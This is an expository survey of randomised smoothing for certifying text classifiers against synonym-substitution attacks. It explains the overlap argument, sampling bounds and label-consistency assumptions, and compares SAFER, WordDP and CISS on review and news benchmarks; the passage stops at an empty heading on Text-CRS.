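# Meaning-preserving text perturbations in randomised smoothing: how they are sampled, what they certify and what they assume about labels

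## How random alterations of a text yield a guarantee, and where labels enter

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, for example film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories by subject. Most are neural networks, and a small edit to a text can change the category they assign. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the film site IMDB. A network labelled a review positive with 96.72% confidence; the review called a movie "funny as hell" and highly recommended it. When Ren and colleagues replaced "funny" with "laughable", a synonym from the lexical database WordNet, the label changed to negative, with 74.78% confidence. Over many reviews, their automated search for such swaps cut the network's accuracy from 84.86% to 2% while changing fewer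 than 4% of the words.

There are too many possible edits to rule out such failures by trying them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace each word of an IMDB review with one of a few similar words, and counted a median of 10³¹ variants per review. A failed attack doesn't rule out such failures either, because a better attack might succeed.

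Randomised smoothing avoids the enumeration. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the submitted text, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. An attacker who changes a word or two only slightly changes which altered copies are likely, so the vote can move only slightly too. The defender can calculate a provable limit on how far it can move.

### Terms

The classifier that labels a single altered copy is the *base classifier*, f. It can be any program that takes in a text and puts out a label. The *perturbation distribution* of a text x is the rule for drawing altered copies z of it, for instance "replace each word with a random pick from its ten nearest synonyms". The *smoothed classifier*, g, is the vote. *CluCERT* (2025), a scheme for certifying large language models, defines it in the usual form:

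g(x) = the class c with the largest p_c(x), where p_c(x) is the probability that f(z) = c for a random copy z of x.

The *threat set* of x holds all the edited texts x′ that an attacker may submit in place of x. The perturbation distribution also covers edited versions of x, but the defender samples from it at random, while the attacker picks the most damaging text in the threat set. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses separate word lists for the threat set and the distribution.

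A *certificate* is a proof, usually at a stated confidence level, that g returns the same label on the whole threat set. If the threat set grows with the amount of editing, such as the number of words changed, the *certified radius* is the largest amount for which the proof holds. *Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test texts that g labels correctly and that have a certificate at that radius.

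### The overlap argument

A text x and an edited version x′ may produce some of the same altered copies. The *overlap* of their perturbation distributions is the sum, over every possible copy z, of the smaller of z's probabilities under x and x′. The overlap is 1 when both texts produce the same copies with the same probabilities, and 0 when they have no copy in common. It equals 1 − D, where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

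Now fix a class c and compare p_c(x) with p_c(x′). Each is the total probability of the copies that f labels c. A copy gets the same label whichever text it came from, so the shared part of its probability counts equally in both totals. Only the unshared part can make a difference, and under either text the unshared part comes to D. Hence

|p_c(x) − p_c(x′)| ≤ D for every class c.

Suppose class a wins the vote on x, and let b be any other class. Moving to x′ costs a at most D and gives b at most D, so a still wins if

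p_a(x) − p_b(x) > 2D.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves this in a few lines for noise added to images, but the proof does not require the inputs to be images. Ye and colleagues prove the counterpart for random synonym replacement. Certifying a whole threat set requires the largest D over every x′ in the set, and most of the mathematical work for text goes into this step.

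In a toy example with two classes, the review is "This film was funny", and the noise replaces only the last word with one of ten equally likely words: funny, amusing, comic, comical, humorous, hilarious, droll, uproarious, witty, entertaining. The attacker submits "This film was laughable". Suppose the list for "laughable" holds the first eight of those words plus "laughable" and "ridiculous". The two lists share eight of their ten words, so the overlap is 0.8 and D is 0.2.

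If f labels nine of the original's ten copies positive, the lead is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the attacker can reduce it by at most 0.4. In the worst case, the attack replaces two positive copies with two negative ones, and positive still wins by seven to three. If f had labelled only six copies positive, the same swap could have left four, and the certificate would have failed.

With two classes the condition becomes p_a(x) > ½ + D. This threshold rises quickly as the attacker changes more words. If the noise alters each word independently and each swap leaves an overlap of 0.8 at its own position, the overlap is 0.64 after two swaps and 0.512 after three, so D is 0.36 and 0.488. A p_a(x) of 0.9 exceeds the threshold for two swaps (0.86) but not for three (0.988), so the certified radius is two words. At four swaps D exceeds one half, and even a unanimous vote cannot meet the condition.

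The argument uses no information about the inside of f, so it works for networks of any size and design, but it must allow for the worst f that fits the votes. Ye and colleagues show that their bound cannot be improved without more information about f, because for any pair of leading vote shares they construct a base classifier on which the worst case occurs. Blum and colleagues show conversely that if some noise protects every base classifier against a given shift of the input whenever the lead exceeds δ, then D for that shift is at most δ, so any noise that gives this protection needs overlap.

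### Gaussian noise for images, and why text needs something else

The technique comes from image classification. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind and Li and colleagues a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the best possible one for Gaussian noise, which adds to every pixel value an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top class has probability at least p₁ and every other class at most p₂, the answer of g stays the same under every change to the image of Euclidean length less than

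R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the Euclidean length of a change is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes.

Cohen and colleagues' proof considers all base classifiers that could have produced the observed vote on x and finds the one that does worst on x′. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on hypothesis tests, shows that this classifier divides the space along a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. With two classes and p₁ = 0.9, the formula gives R = 1.28σ. The overlap condition would give only 1.05σ for the same vote, because it does not use how much likelier each copy is under one image than under the other. When the noise picks uniformly from word lists of equal length, a copy is either equally likely under both texts or impossible under one of them, so the two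 methods agree.

On ImageNet, a benchmark set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. The larger radius required four times as much noise, and standard accuracy fell from 67% to 44%.

The noise has to suit the threat set. Gaussian noise suits attacks bounded in Euclidean distance. Blum and colleagues show that when an attacker may shift every pixel by up to a fixed amount, any noise that works for all base classifiers needs a variance that grows in proportion to the number of pixels, until the noise obscures the image.

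Numerical noise suits text even less well. Adding 0.3 to a pixel value gives another pixel value, but a number can't be added to a word, and the edits people worry about are swaps, insertions and deletions. One can add Gaussian noise to the vectors a network uses to represent words, but the attacker submits words, so a guarantee still requires working out how far each permitted edit moves the vectors.

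The alternative is discrete noise. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (2024) points out that the only possible alteration to a string of zeros and ones is to flip bits, so the noise flips each bit with some probability. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) compares this with Gaussian noise on the same data. Adding Gaussian noise and rounding back to 0 or 1 amounts to flipping bits at random, and the certificate computed directly for the flips is always tighter than the Gaussian one.

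With discrete noise, finding the worst case is in general a combinatorial problem. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes a standard solution, which is to group the copies into regions where the ratio of the two probabilities is constant and solve a linear program over the regions. This is practical when there are few regions. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the Neyman–Pearson argument to inputs with a discrete part and a continuous part.

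### Counting a finite number of votes

The probabilities p_c(x) are totals over all possible copies, and for a review of ordinary length nobody can compute them exactly. The defender has to sample. Cohen and colleagues do it in two steps. They label 100 noisy copies to guess which class wins. Then they label a fresh batch, 100,000 in most of their experiments, and count how many of these n copies go to that class. (The batch has to be fresh, because a class picked for doing well in one sample will tend to look better in that sample than it really is.)

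Suppose a class receives k of the n votes. The *Clopper–Pearson lower bound* is the probability p at which the class would receive at least k votes with probability exactly α. If the true probability were lower than p, a count this high would be even less likely. The bound therefore exceeds the true probability with probability at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.001. They assign all the remaining probability to the runner-up and use both values in the formula for R. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure *abstains*, meaning that it issues no certificate.

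When all n votes agree, the bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, that is 0.933 for 100 votes and 0.993 for 1,000. Three swaps in the toy case needed 0.988, so 1,000 unanimous votes can certify them but 100 cannot. With Gaussian noise, the number of votes limits the radius that can be certified. Certifying 4σ takes about 100,000 votes, even if f gives the same answer everywhere. Ye and colleagues use a different bound, Hoeffding's inequality, with 5,000 votes per text. For two classes at 99% confidence, it requires the measured lead to exceed 2D by at least 0.046.

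An abstention means only that the proof failed, not that an attack exists. The certificate applies to g, the ideal vote over all possible copies, but a user gets the result of a finite vote. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker inside the certified radius cannot change the winner but may be able to push the vote close to a tie, which would make a deployed system with few samples abstain. On unattacked ImageNet images, abstentions fell from 12% with 100 votes to 1% with 10,000.

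### Training on the same noise

The guarantee holds however f is trained, but a certificate needs a wide lead, and a network trained only on clean text may well mislabel copies full of odd substitutions. Cohen and colleagues note that at moderately high σ, noisy images have almost nothing in common with natural ones, so training on natural images doesn't prepare a network to label noisy ones correctly. They therefore add the same kind of noise to every training image and keep its label. Ye and colleagues do the same with randomly altered sentences.

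There is also a mathematical reason to train on noisy copies. The defender wants f to have a high probability of giving a noisy copy the right label, and minimising the usual training loss on noisy copies raises a lower bound on a smooth approximation of that probability. When Cohen and colleagues trained with one noise level and voted with another, certified accuracy dropped, and too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much.

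### Two assumptions about labels

True labels appear nowhere in the overlap argument. They come in at two other points, and each brings an assumption with it.

*Label consistency of the noise* is the assumption that the label of x is still correct for a randomly altered copy of x, or can at least be inferred from that copy. Training depends on this assumption when the defender gives the altered text the original label. The vote also depends on it, because the smoothed classifier g can be right only if most copies contain enough information for the base classifier f to predict the label.

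*Label consistency of the threat set* is the assumption that every text the attacker may submit has the same true label as x. Jia and colleagues state explicitly that a substitute word "ought not to change the label", and they choose their word lists so that substitutions are likely to preserve it. Ye and colleagues likewise expect every text in the threat set to mean the same to a human reader.

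Either assumption can hold without the other. Suppose the review is "This film was very funny" and the attacker can only replace "film" with "movie", which preserves the label. The noise, however, blanks out four of the five words, chosen at random. Four in five copies then lose "funny", and the remaining word, such as "was", doesn't indicate the verdict. If f classifies all those copies as negative, perhaps because negative reviews were more common in the training data, negative wins by 0.8 to 0.2. The attacker's edit matters only in the one copy in five that keeps the second word, so D is 0.2. The lead of 0.6 exceeds 2D = 0.4, so the certificate holds. It correctly proves that g calls a favourable review negative, with or without the attack. If f were less biased towards negative, the vote might be close and there would be no certificate. The noise reduces accuracy and certified accuracy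 here, but it doesn't invalidate the proof.

The earlier toy case shows the reverse. All ten copies of "This film was funny" are favourable (f misread one of them), so the noise keeps the label. Most readers would take "This film was laughable" as a negative review, but the certificate covers it, so g has to label both sentences "positive". When g classifies the edited text, the noise replaces "laughable" with a kinder word eight times in ten, which removes the real change of meaning along with the attack. The certificate therefore proves that g misclassifies the edited sentence, and a larger certified radius would only cover more texts of this sort.

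Most real attacks are less clear-cut. The review that Ren and colleagues altered still ends with its recommendation, so a reader would probably still call it positive. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) has a review whose prediction goes from 93% positive to 58.14% negative after replacements such as "astonishing" for "incredible" and "proficient" for "masterful". The praise is a little fainter, but the reviewer still clearly loved the film. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) prints a hostile review in which the "bad" movie becomes "tough" and the "poor" acting becomes "short". The rest of that review is hostile enough to keep it negative, but in a one-line review the same swaps would leave very little to indicate the reviewer's opinion. No theorem about g can establish how often such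 substitutions change the label, so human judges have to assess that.

A certificate proves that the answer is constant, but that answer may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues make this distinction for ordinary predictions, calling a prediction "accurate" if the finite vote returns g(x) and "correct" if it matches the true label. With 10,000 votes per ImageNet picture, 69% of predictions were both, and 30% were accurate but incorrect. Certified accuracy partly addresses this by counting only inputs that g classifies correctly before any attack, but it gives the edited versions the label of the original. A certified accuracy of 80% therefore means at least 80% accuracy under attack (up to sampling error) only if every edit in the threat set preserves the label. Otherwise, some of the texts in that 80% have an edited version that g must misclassify, because the true label changes while g's answer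 stays the same.

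## SAFER: replacing words at random from synonym neighbourhoods

The toy case of "funny" and "laughable" used invented word lists. SAFER, the scheme of Ye and colleagues, builds such lists automatically for a whole vocabulary. Each word gets a short list of words that the attacker may substitute for it and a longer list from which SAFER samples its random replacements. As far as Ye and colleagues knew, SAFER was the first method to reach a useful certified accuracy with BERT, a large network pretrained on general text.

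### Two lists for every word

The attacker's list, the *synonym set*, comes from GloVe, a public collection of vectors that represent each word by a few hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

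Antonyms also occur in similar contexts, so plain GloVe vectors make poor synonym lists. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". Their remedy, *counter-fitting*, shifts the vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties, using 31,828 known synonym pairs and 12,802 known antonym pairs. The first penalty applies when synonyms lie apart, and the second when antonyms have a cosine similarity above 0. The third applies when words that started close together drift apart, which preserves most of the information in the original vectors. Afterwards the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

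Ye and colleagues apply counter-fitting to the word vectors and remove directions that nearly all of them share. They then count two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.8. In their experiments, the attacker may replace every word of a text at once, each with any of its synonyms.

The noise uses the longer list, the *perturbation set*. Ye and colleagues link every word to its synonyms, the synonyms to their own synonyms, and so on until no new words are found. If the group has at most K words, each member's perturbation set is the whole group. If it has more, each member's set is the K words in the group closest to it, including itself. The default is K = 100.

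The longer list is meant to create overlap between a word's candidates and those of its replacement. If the noise were sampled only from direct synonyms, the two words might share few candidates, and the certificate would fail after a few swaps.

To make a noisy copy, the defender replaces each word independently with a random pick from its perturbation set, and every candidate has the same probability. At K = 100, a word from a large group therefore keeps its place in only one copy in a hundred, while a word without synonyms always stays. (A later scheme, *Text-CRS* (2023), drops the equal probabilities and takes account of how close each substitute is to the original.)

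### From word overlaps to a certificate

For each word x, let P_x be its perturbation set, and let q_x be the smallest share of P_x that also belongs to the perturbation set of a synonym x′:

q_x = min over x′ of |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|.

If the least favourable synonym has 97 of the same 100 candidates, q_x is 0.97.

Certifying the whole threat set requires the edited text that overlaps least with the original, and the independence of the picks makes it easy to find. The number of possible copies of a text is the product of the sizes of its lists. The number of copies that an edited text can also produce is the product of the sizes of the intersections. The overlap is therefore a product too, with one factor for every changed word. An attacker who wants to make it as small as possible takes the least favourable synonym at each position. If the rules allow only R changes, the attacker makes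 them at the R positions with the lowest q. So the largest D anywhere in the threat set is

D = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R.

This calculation requires a word and its synonym to have lists of equal length, so that a shared copy is equally likely under both texts. Synonyms always belong to the same group, so their lists are equally long: either both contain K candidates or both contain the whole group.

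SAFER certifies the text if the correct class's lead, as a share of the 5,000 votes, exceeds 2D by more than the sampling margin, which is 0.046 with two classes and 0.050 with five.

If 20 words in a review have q = 0.97 and the rest have q = 1, the product is 0.97²⁰ = 0.544, so D is about 0.456. In a two-class task, the top class then needs more than 95.6% of all possible copies. With the sampling margin, it needs at least 4,897 of the 5,000 votes. With 22 such words, even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify the review.

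Ye and colleagues' bound is the best possible given only the vote shares, so no other calculation from the same shares could certify these reviews. A particular base classifier proves this. It gives the winning label to every copy that only the original text can produce, and the runner-up's label to every copy that only the worst edited text can produce. It labels the copies that both texts can produce in whatever proportions reproduce the observed vote. When the attacker replaces the original text with the edited one, the winner's share falls by exactly D and the runner-up's rises by exactly D.

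That classifier would have to ignore what the copies mean and react to the few candidate words that appear in one text's lists but not the other's. A trained network is unlikely to do this, so many texts without a certificate are probably safe.

### Words that cost the certificate nothing

Real reviews are much longer than 20 words. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the kind of synonym attack SAFER defends against, gives an average of 229 words for IMDB. With K = 100, any word that reduces the overlap has a q of at most 0.99, and 65 such words rule out a certificate even if the vote is unanimous. A review of average length can therefore be certified only if at least 165 of its words have q = 1.

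A word has q = 1 if it has no synonyms, since the attacker can't change it, or if its whole group fits within K. For example, if "film", "movie" and "picture" form a complete group, all three have the same perturbation set, so "This film was funny" and "This movie was funny" produce the same noisy copies with the same probabilities. The swap has no effect on the vote, whatever the base classifier does.

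In effect, the smoothed classifier g treats such a group as a single word. Jia and colleagues had considered doing this explicitly, by giving all words in a group the same vector, but rejected the idea. Their attacker's list for each word contained its eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, up to a maximum distance. When they followed the chains of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Of the remaining words, 79% had no neighbours.

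SAFER builds its lists by a different rule, so its groups will have different sizes, but the comparison explains what K does. With no limit on K, every group would act as a single word, and every text with a clear winning label would get a certificate. If "good" and "bad" were in the same group, g would return the same label whichever one the text contained. Limiting K prevents this by giving distant members of a large group different candidates, but this also lowers q below 1.

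A classifier can also gain certified accuracy by relying on words that the attacker cannot change, as Jia and colleagues noticed in their experiments. They did not regard this as a sound strategy for robustness in general, so they deleted every word outside the vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors before classifying a review. SAFER creates a similar incentive, because only words without synonyms stay the same in every noisy training copy. They are therefore more dependable clues than a word that the noise replaces 99 times in 100.

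### The interval method as a baseline

Ye and colleagues compared SAFER with *interval bound propagation*, a method without random noise that Jia and colleagues had used a year earlier. For each position in the text, the method takes the vectors of all permitted words and records the lowest and highest value of every coordinate. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take given the ranges of its inputs. For a film review, the network outputs a single score, which is positive or negative. If the whole range of possible scores has the correct sign, no combination of permitted swaps can change the answer.

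The ranges are usually wider than they need to be, because the box contains many points that correspond to no word, and the calculation lets every unit take its extreme value even when no single text could produce all the extremes together. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to keep its worst-case loss small, which in their experiments lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) note in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* that the excess width can grow exponentially with the number of layers, which makes the method a poor fit for deep networks such as BERT.

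Where the interval method works, it needs far less computation than SAFER. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while SAFER would need five million classifications for as many reviews. The interval certificate also applies to the network itself and has no sampling error.

### Certified accuracy on film and product reviews

The direct comparison on IMDB uses the same type of network for both methods, a CNN (a fairly small network that processes a few neighbouring words at a time). SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 81.16%. Jia and colleagues' method reached 79.74%, and a similar interval method by Huang and colleagues 78.74%. Ye and colleagues tested on 1,250 reviews, so the lead of 1.4 points amounts to about 18 reviews. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which makes this result weak evidence that SAFER is better on a CNN. (Jia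 and colleagues' own paper has a lower figure, 74.2%, but it refers to a different attacker's list.)

SAFER's larger advantage is that it works with other networks. With BERT, its certified accuracy was 87.35%, which is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack within the threat set, up to sampling error. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 91% on unaltered reviews but only 20.1% under a single published attack. With a character-level CNN, SAFER's certified accuracy was 82.03%. The interval methods in the comparison start from word vectors, so they don't apply directly to networks that take characters or word fragments as input.

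On Amazon product reviews, which have five possible labels, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 24.92%, against 14.00% for Jia and colleagues' method and 12.36% for Huang and colleagues'. With 6,500 test reviews, this gap is too large to be explained by chance. But SAFER's accuracy is still low. A classifier that gives every review the same label is perfectly robust, so its certified accuracy equals the share of reviews with that label. If the five labels were equally common in the test set, it would score 20%, which is above both interval methods and not far below SAFER.

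Ye and colleagues also varied K for the CNN on IMDB. The last row of the table is the difference between the first two.

| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered reviews (%) | 88.47 | 88.48 | 88.09 | 84.83 | 67.54 |
| Certified accuracy (%) | 65.58 | 77.32 | 81.16 | 79.98 | 65.13 |
| Difference (points) | 22.89 | 11.16 | 6.93 | 4.85 | 2.41 |

Certified accuracy is almost the same at K = 20 and K = 1000, for opposite reasons. At K = 20 the smoothed classifier is usually right, but the lists of neighbouring words overlap too little to prove that it will stay right. At K = 1000 nearly every correct answer gets a certificate, but about a third of the answers are wrong. The best compromise is near K = 100. At K = 50 SAFER would have fallen behind both interval methods, so its narrow lead with the CNN depends on choosing K well.

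The table also gives indirect evidence that many reviews contain important words from groups with more than 250 members. Raising K from 250 to 1000 lowers accuracy by 17 points, although it changes nothing for words in groups of 250 or fewer. Ye and colleagues consider the choice of perturbation set critical. They call their construction a heuristic that may not be optimal and leave the search for a better one to later work.

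### What the lists assume about meaning

In SAFER, a synonym of a synonym need not be a synonym. The cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 allows an angle of about 37 degrees between two synonyms. Two steps along a chain of synonyms can therefore cover 74 degrees, which reduces the similarity to 0.28, and three steps can exceed 90 degrees, the angle to which counter-fitting tries to push antonyms. The threshold can thus keep "good" and "bad" out of each other's synonym sets while still allowing both into the same group.

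Some drift in meaning is tolerable in the noise as long as most copies still reveal the label, and the accuracy figures give a rough test of this. Raising K from 20 to 100 lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews by 0.4 points, so a CNN trained on the noisy copies can still identify the label from them, although the noise replaces nearly every word that belongs to a large group. At K = 1000 the noise has destroyed much of the evidence for the label. These figures don't show that a human reader would give the copies the same label, since a network can learn to use clues that survive the noise even when the text no longer makes sense.

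Label consistency is a stricter requirement for the threat set, because every edited text must keep the original label. The attacker may use only direct synonyms, not chains of them. But the vectors are an imperfect guide to meaning even for close neighbours. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "British" still included "London" and "BBC". Mrkšić and colleagues compared the adjusted GloVe vectors with a human ranking of word pairs by similarity and found a rank correlation of 0.58, up from 0.41 before the adjustment. The average correlation between individual annotators was 0.67.

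The lists also ignore context, so a word has the same synonyms whichever sense the author meant. In attacks that Jia and colleagues print, which use similar vectors, a "creepy guy" becomes a "terrifying buddy", an "incredible" achievement becomes "unthinkable", and a sequel "marred" by its songs is now "tempered" by them. These swaps passed a filter that bars substitutes if they make the surrounding words much less probable under a language model. SAFER's threat set has no such filter, so it admits these swaps and stranger ones whenever the words pass the 0.8 threshold.

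The human evidence from the time covers a much weaker attacker. Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers 100 altered film reviews that had fooled the classifier, and 92.3% of the answers matched the sentiment of the original. Their attack used a language model to discard substitutes that didn't fit the context, and it left common articles and prepositions alone. It could change at most 20% of the words and changed 14.7% on average. They note that a higher limit would make the attack succeed more often but lower the quality of the texts. SAFER's certificates cover texts in which every word with a synonym has changed at once, and the study didn't test any texts like that.

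SAFER also assumes that the attacker uses the defender's table. A SAFER certificate covers the WordNet swap of "funny" for "laughable" only if the adjusted vectors also place the two words within the threshold. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, object that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym set, which they call "often unrealistic in practice". The three attacks in their tests each take substitutes from a different source: WordNet, counter-fitted vectors, and HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) applies SAFER's uniform sampling to models that rank search results, and builds the noise directly from the synonym set used in the attack.

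A defender can respond by adding words to the synonym sets. Each added word gives the attacker another option, which can lower q, and may join two separate groups. The merged group may no longer fit inside K, so words that previously didn't weaken the certificate begin to weaken it. Larger synonym sets therefore tend to produce fewer certificates, and they also make it more likely that some permitted edit changes the true label.

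Misspellings and invented words lie outside any table. Ye and colleagues mention such "out-of-list" attacks as future work. They suggest a naive remedy, adding one special token that stands for any unknown word to every word's synonym set, but expect that better procedures exist. This remedy would work badly in their construction. The token would connect all words, so the whole vocabulary would become a single group. Each word's q would also depend on how many candidates it shares with the token, whose list holds only K words. For most of the vocabulary, the two lists would have little or nothing in common, so a single unknown word could bring D close to 1.

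## WordDP, CISS and Text-CRS: fitting the noise to the edit

SAFER samples substitutes uniformly, so it replaces "good" with a close synonym only as often as with a word several links down the synonym chain, although the close synonym preserves much more of the meaning. Later schemes try to fit the noise to the edit. WordDP gives more weight to copies that barely change the classifier's output, CISS adds noise to a learned encoding of the text, and Text-CRS ranks each word's synonyms and samples the nearest ones most often. Text-CRS also has separate noise for reordered, inserted and deleted words, which SAFER's certificate doesn't cover.

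### WordDP: weights from the classifier's own scores

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, borrow from a method for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one record. A random procedure A is *ε-differentially private* if, for any two databases B and B′ that differ in one record and any set O of outputs,

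P[A(B) in O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(B′) in O].

WordDP treats the text as the database and its words as the records. The second database is the same text after an attacker has replaced up to L words with synonyms. If ε is small, the attack can hardly change the probability of any output.

To decide which copies to favour, WordDP uses the *exponential mechanism*, a standard way to make random choices differentially private. Let F(z) be the list of probabilities that the base classifier gives to the classes for a copy z. The copy's utility is

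u(z) = exp(−‖F(z) − F(x)‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities. The utility is 1 if the copy leaves the scores unchanged, and lower the more it changes them. The probability of drawing z is proportional to exp(ε·u(z)/2Δ), where Δ = 1 − 1/e is the gap that Wang and colleagues calculate between the highest and the lowest utility.

The weights therefore depend on the classifier's scores and not on how similar the words are. A replacement that reverses the meaning of a review gets full weight if it leaves the classifier's scores unchanged. The preference is also mild, since the most favoured copy is only e^(ε/2) times as likely as the least favoured one, or 1.65 times at ε = 1.

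To draw copies this way, the defender would first have to classify every sentence in the pool. Wang and colleagues instead draw copies uniformly and multiply each copy's scores by its weight before adding them up, so n copies take only n + 1 runs of the classifier.

The certificate compares these weighted average scores. Write P_c(x) for the average score of class c. Class a is certified if

P_a(x) > e^(2ε) · P_b(x) for every other class b.

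An attack can at worst divide a's score by e^ε and multiply b's by e^ε, so a still comes out ahead. With two classes, the winner needs an average score of 0.73 at ε = 0.5, 0.88 at ε = 1 and 0.95 at ε = 1.5. On IMDB hardly any review received a certificate once ε was near 1.5. (The calculation of Δ assumes that the total change in the scores is at most 1. It can reach 2, when all the probability moves from one class to another, so the true ε may be up to 37% larger than the stated one.)

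A more basic difficulty is that the original and the attacked text must be able to produce the same perturbed copies, because the guarantee compares each copy's probability under the two texts. Wang and colleagues assume that a word and its synonyms all share one synonym set, but this is not enough if the pool contains only sentences within L swaps of the submitted text. An attacker who makes L swaps then changes which sentences are in the pool, and some copies of the original can no longer be produced.

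The pools do match if they contain every combination of synonyms. Uniform sampling would then produce the same copies with the same probabilities for both texts, as it does for SAFER's complete groups, so any winner could be certified without the factor e^(2ε). That factor is needed only because the weights depend on which of the two texts is the input.

Wang and colleagues attacked a small recurrent network with the search by Ren and colleagues, then measured the share of certified texts that the smoothed classifier still labelled correctly. On IMDB, the share was 97.2% for WordDP at its best setting and 72.7% for SAFER. On AG News, a collection of news stories in four subjects, it was 71.9% for WordDP and 64.7% for SAFER. Without a defence, accuracy on attacked texts was below 20% on both datasets.

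WordDP labelled nearly all the clean texts in the comparison correctly, so the shares should have been close to 100% if the certificates had covered these attacks. On AG News, more than a quarter of the certified texts had an attacked version that WordDP mislabelled. The attack takes its substitutes from WordNet, so some may have been missing from the defender's lists. The shifting pool may also have contributed. WordDP's clearest advantage is speed. It took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review, against 230 for SAFER. Wang and colleagues attribute SAFER's slowness to the intersections of synonym sets, but these depend only on the vocabulary, so a defender could compute them once and store them.

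### CISS: Gaussian noise behind an encoder

Gaussian noise has a tight certificate, but it can only be added to numbers. CISS, by Zhao and colleagues, therefore uses an encoder s to turn the text into a vector and adds the noise to that vector. The base classifier labels the noisy vector, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes, as usual.

Zhao and colleagues measure R, Cohen and colleagues' radius for Gaussian noise, around the encoding. Their theorem adds a condition on the encoder: there must be a bound R̂ such that

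‖s(x) − s(x′)‖₂ ≤ R̂ for every x′ in the threat set.

If R̂ ≤ R, g gives the same label to the whole threat set, because the encoding of every permitted edit lies inside a ball on which the vote cannot change.

To find R̂ without trying every edit, Zhao and colleagues apply interval bound propagation to the encoder, a shallow CNN. This gives a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate of the encoding. They take the larger of the two possible deviations in each coordinate, and R̂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. BERT comes after the noise, where the proof requires no knowledge of the network, so they don't have to propagate intervals through BERT's many layers.

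The encoder has to map all the permitted versions of a text to nearby points, because even a unanimous result from 30,000 votes, the number Zhao and colleagues use, gives a radius of only about 3.5σ. Training therefore adds a penalty whenever R̂ comes too close to R. The encoder can avoid this penalty at any noise level by rescaling its output, so σ hardly matters. On Yelp reviews, certified accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as σ went from 0.5 to 4.

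Zhao and colleagues compared the methods using Jia and colleagues' attacker lists, with no limit on how many words the attacker may change:

| Certified accuracy (%) | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Interval method with a CNN | 83.81 | 68.60 |
| SAFER with BERT | 80.63 | 69.20 |
| CISS with BERT | 90.58 | 76.45 |

SAFER's 69.20% on IMDB is 18 points below the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues reported for the same kind of network with their own lists. The choice of lists matters more here than the choice between SAFER and CISS. Zhao and colleagues attribute SAFER's low score to the chains of synonyms, which force many unrelated words into the same group. Gaining robustness with SAFER also lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 82%. The CISS bound seems fairly tight, because accuracy on IMDB under an actual attack with the same lists was 78.29%, less than two points above the certified figure.

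Zhao and colleagues also present their noise as a causal intervention. In their example, professional critics use more jargon and write harsher reviews, so a classifier may learn to treat jargon as a sign of a bad review. Adding noise to the encoding is supposed to break such links between style and label. The theorem holds without this interpretation, and it covers only the edits for which R̂ was calculated. When they combined word swaps with changes to sentence structure, CISS still classified 74.4% of IMDB reviews correctly, but no certificate applies to that result.

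Other papers add Gaussian noise to word vectors or inside the network. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, add it to the hidden layers and also mask words to which the loss is most sensitive. Their radius limits how far the word vectors may move. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, scale the noise on each word's vector to its distance from the word's furthest listed synonym. They report accuracy under attack but no certified accuracy.

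### Text-CRS: a staircase of synonyms

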